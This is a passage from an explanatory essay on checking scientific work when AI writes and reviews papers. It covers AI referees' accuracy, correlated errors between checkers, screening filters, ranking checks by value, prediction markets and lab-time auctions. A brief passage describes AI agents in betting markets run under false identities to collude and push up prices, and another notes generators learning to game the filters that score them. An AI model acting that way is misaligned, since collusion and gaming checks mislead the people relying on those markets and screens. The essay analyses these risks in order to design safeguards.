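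Comparing 89.7% with 21.1% exaggerates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues left duplicated images and other kinds of error out of their test, and they graded the answers more leniently. In the original test, o3 had already found 63% of the equation and proof errors at least once in four attempts, but none of the duplicated images.

High recall is not enough, because a checker that flags nearly every paper does not help anyone choose which to examine. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that one open model, GPT-OSS 120B, flagged "clear errors" in over 90% of the articles from six journals. Other models make mostly sound criticisms but miss many of the problems that experts find. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms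 were sound, but they covered only 27% of the points that human experts had listed. The older GPT-5.2 covered 32%, so a newer model is not always a better reviewer.

The time experts spend sorting good criticisms from bad ones can cancel much of the saving from AI review. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of them for 30 cents a paper. At that price, screening all of arXiv's submissions for October 2026 would cost about $13,000. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many of the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right. If an expert needs five minutes to assess each comment, assessing those on one paper takes more than four hours on average, almost as long as the five hours a referee typically spends on a report.

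Authors are the best people to do this sorting, because they know the work and their numbers grow with the number of papers. Google let authors try its system before they submitted to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and the system reviewed more than 4,700 drafts. Of the authors who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found significant theoretical errors, meaning errors that took over an hour to fix. But only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Fewer than 900 authors replied, and those who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply.

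AI referees, like human ones, come closest to actually checking a result in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In biology, they can catch a wrong statistical test or a missing control, but they can't verify that the cells behaved as described.

### Checkers that share the author's blind spots

Agreement between two checkers is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of papers contain a serious error, and an AI checker passes every sound paper and catches 80% of the flawed ones. Then 2.2% of the papers that pass are flawed. Adding an equally accurate second checker whose misses are independent of the first's reduces this share to 0.4%. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors, the share stays at 2.2%.

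The danger is greatest when a model checks its own writing. The errors left in its draft are the ones it missed the first time, so it may catch only 20% of them. Then 8.2% of the papers that pass are flawed, only slightly less than the 10% before checking.

Litvak's test shows how much the misses of different systems can overlap. Each of the eleven systems missed between 29 and 70 of the 100 planted errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and probably at least one system would have caught each of the 100. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven errors. Litvak had made each of these seven by deleting something the paper needed. One deletion was the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, the paper leaves open the possibility that they hid unfavourable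 results.

Combining different systems still helped. Together they found 93 errors, while the best one alone found 71. Running the same model three times added nothing. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found limited overlap between models. Of the planted errors found by at least one of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models, only 32% were found by all three.

A journal that can run two AI checks should therefore use models from different companies. A different kind of check, such as a proof assistant or a rerun of the code, is better still because it does not rely on a language model to detect errors. In Gehrunger's case, researchers could measure overlap directly by planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs. The difference in detection rates would show how much of the fall from 6% to 1.5% is real.

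### Papers that are easier to check

Ma doubts that better AI referees will be enough. Paper mills, which sell fake papers, will keep using whatever gets past the current checks. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, but someone still has to run even a better checker on each one.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. A checker could then examine one link without reconstructing the whole argument. Blueprints might also help with omissions, because a claim with no evidence attached is easier to notice than a missing sentence. If a blueprint takes the author ten hours and saves each checker two, five checks would make up for the author's time. Most papers have only two or three referees, so a net saving would depend on later readers also checking the paper. Ma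 has built a prototype, but nobody has shown that it saves time in practice.

Requirements like this can become formalities. In a trial published in 2019, Hair and colleagues randomly selected some of the animal studies submitted to *PLOS ONE* and required their authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist, a standard list of details that such papers should report. No paper in either group ended up reporting everything on the list. Results were somewhat better at the *Nature* journals, where the share of animal studies that reported on four basic safeguards, including randomisation and blinding, rose from zero to 16% after a checklist became mandatory. An AI model can fill in a blueprint as easily as it can write a paper, so blueprints will be useful only if someone checks the links.

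### Filtering before the experiment

When a laboratory has far more candidates than it can test, an inexpensive computational filter can choose which ones to try. Suppose 1% of 100,000 candidate molecules work, and the filter passes 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. It would pass 5,750 molecules, of which 800, or about 14%, work. If the laboratory can test 500 molecules, it can expect to find about 70 that work with the filter and about 5 without it.

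| Situation | Good candidates among those available to test | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, 500 tests | 1% | 5 |
| Filter as described, 500 tests | 14% | 70 |
| Filter passes every good candidate, 500 tests | 17% | 84 |
| Filter passes only 1% of bad candidates, 500 tests | 45% | 223 |
| Filter as described, 1,000 tests | 14% | 139 |

The laboratory gains far more from a filter that rejects bad candidates than from one that keeps every good candidate. The original filter discards 200 good candidates, but this hardly matters when the laboratory can't test most of the 800 it keeps. Cutting the pass rate for bad candidates from 5% to 1% helps more than doubling the laboratory's size would.

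A filter is more likely to pass bad candidates if the program that generates them has learned to produce what the filter scores highly. *Scaling Science* points out that some protein design programs use the same kind of structure predictor to create designs and to score them. The developers of one such program, BindCraft, found that many designs did not work even though another predictor, AlphaFold 3, had scored them well. In the example, if the share of bad candidates that pass the filter rose from 5% to 20%, the expected number of finds would fall from 70 to 19.

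Laboratory results can help correct a filter that passes too many bad candidates, but they provide little information about the good ones it rejects. Testing rejects at random would be slow, since only about one in 470 is good. A quicker method is to run the filter on molecules known to work but not used in its training, and count how many it rejects.

*Scaling Science* recommends choosing the candidate and the test together, based on scientific value, reliability and cost, instead of putting every candidate through the same series of screens. Researchers might test an obviously promising molecule in the lab right away, but run a longer simulation of a doubtful one first. Such methods suit drug and materials research, where past experiments show how well a screen works. They offer little for questions about lifelong diets, because there are hardly any past answers to check a screen against.

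### Ranking claims by what a check would change

The value of checking a claim depends on how much knowing the answer would improve people's decisions. A filter picks the candidates most likely to be right, but a claim that is almost certainly right may not need a check.

Let p be the probability that a claim is right. Compared with ignoring the claim, acting on it gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. Without a check, people should act only if the expected gain, pG, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)L. The most they can expect is therefore pG − (1 − p)L or zero, whichever is larger. With a perfect check, they act only when the claim is right, and can expect pG. The check is worth the difference:

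value of a perfect check = min(pG, (1 − p)L)

If people would have acted anyway, the check spares them the expected loss. If they would have held back, it secures the expected gain. Suppose that a real check settles the question with probability κ and otherwise reveals nothing. Dividing its value by its cost, c, gives a figure for ranking claims:

priority = κ × min(pG, (1 − p)L) / c

A check's priority is the value of a perfect check divided by the effective checking cost. A check with a priority above 1 is worth more than it costs. The figures for these three claims are invented.

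| Claim | p | G | L | Value of a perfect check | κ | c | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's new encryption code is secure | 0.95 | $1 million | $10 million | $500,000 | 0.9 | $50,000 | 9 |
| An old drug slows dementia | 0.1 | $500 million | $100 million | $50 million | 0.9 | $30 million | 1.5 |
| Robins navigate by a newly proposed mechanism | 0.5 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 | $100,000 | 0.5 |

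The encryption code ranks first, although it is probably secure, because a failure would cost much more than an audit. The claim about robins is the most uncertain, but it ranks last because little depends on it. Its priority is below 1, so by this measure checking it isn't worth the cost, though biologists who care about the answer for its own sake could reasonably set G higher.

Ranking by priority can go wrong when one check uses most of the budget. A funder with exactly $30 million who paid for the audit first could no longer afford the trial. The audit is worth $450,000 on average and the trial $45 million, so the funder should pay for the trial instead. Ranking works best for choosing among many checks that each cost a small share of the budget.

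The formula also holds only if the answer arrives in time to inform decisions. If doctors and patients had to make a third of the relevant decisions before the dementia trial finished, the trial's value would fall by a third and its priority would fall to 1.0. Slow checks therefore rank lower than their costs alone would suggest, and it can make sense to start one before anyone urgently needs the result.

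### Betting on replication

One way to estimate p is to let researchers bet in a prediction market, where a share pays $1 if a finding replicates and nothing if it fails. A share price of 60 cents implies a chance of replication of about 60%.

In 2021 Gordon and colleagues pooled the results of four projects in which researchers had traded in prediction markets on whether 103 findings, mostly from psychology and economics, would replicate. The trading took place before the replications were complete. If a price above 50 cents is counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate, 73% of the markets' predictions were correct. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing the same answer every time would have been right about 50% of the time. On average, traders overestimated the chance that a finding would replicate.

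Surveys of researchers in the same projects were right 71% of the time, so most of the useful information came from asking knowledgeable people, and betting added little. Both methods were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Neither can replace replication, but either can help to choose which findings to replicate. *The Verification Bottleneck: Managing Trust in Post-AGI Science* proposes using prediction markets this way, along with statistical thresholds and software that looks for anomalies.

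A prediction market can pay out only if someone eventually tests the finding. Organisers can limit the cost by replicating a random sample of the findings and refunding the bets on the rest. Prediction markets do not suit claims about what will prevent disease in 40 years, because few traders would wait that long for their money.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest markets in which AI agents bet computing credits on untested hypotheses. Agents could price millions of ideas, far more than human traders could. But a thousand agents based on one model may contribute little more than a single opinion, and the price would then seem to reflect many more independent opinions than it did. Someone could also run many agents under false identities to push up the price of a favoured idea. Tomašev and colleagues recommend identity checks and monitoring for collusion, but accept that giving AI agents lasting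 identities is an unsolved problem.

### Bidding for laboratory time

Tomašev and colleagues also propose using markets to allocate laboratory resources. Experiments often need several things at once, which ordinary auctions handle badly. An AI agent might win time on a spectrometer but fail to get the chemicals for the experiment, and the time would be wasted.

In a combinatorial auction, bidders can make a single offer for a package of items. Suppose a laboratory auctions one week on a furnace and one on a microscope. Team A offers $10,000 for both but has no use for either alone. Team B offers $4,000 for the furnace, and Team C offers $3,000 for the microscope. Team A wins both weeks because its offer is higher than the other two combined. If Team C had offered $7,000, Teams B and C would have won with a combined $11,000, and Team A would have paid nothing. In separate auctions, Team A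 could have bought the furnace week for just over $4,000 and then been outbid for the microscope.

Nobody has tried this with AI agents across many laboratories, but NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn is a small precedent. In the 1990s, the teams building its instruments could trade their allowances of mass, power, data and money with each other. The instruments' total cost grew by less than 1%, and their total mass fell. It is hard to know how much the trading helped, because there was no identical mission without it for comparison.

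Tomašev and colleagues also propose a way to pay for replication. When a discovery began to earn money, a contract would hold back part of the income until an independent laboratory had reproduced the result. The laboratory would receive a fee. The discoverer might bribe the laboratory to confirm a false result, so the system would assign laboratories at random and hide the discoverer's identity from them. This could work for a new catalyst or drug target, but it would provide no money to replicate findings that earn no income.

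Unfashionable questions can be neglected in both auctions and rankings, especially when value is measured in money. Suppose the old drug in the ranking example treated a tropical disease instead of dementia and improved patients' health just as much, but the patients could pay only a fiftieth as much. G would fall to $10 million and the trial's priority to 0.03. A public funder can avoid this by measuring G in years of healthy life. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that charities could promise in advance to pay for a successful treatment, as they have done for vaccines, and that a small levy on commercial discoveries could fund basic science.

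Basic science is harder to rank fairly because its value may not be clear for decades. A funder could reserve a tenth of its checks for claims drawn at random from all those submitted. It would lose no more than about a tenth of the value of the ranked checks, and less if the lowest-ranked claims matter least. The random checks would also show how often claims are wrong in areas that the ranking overlooks. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen claims failed, the funder could estimate the overall failure rate at 20%, give or take 11 percentage points, and use that to correct the probabilities in the next ranking.
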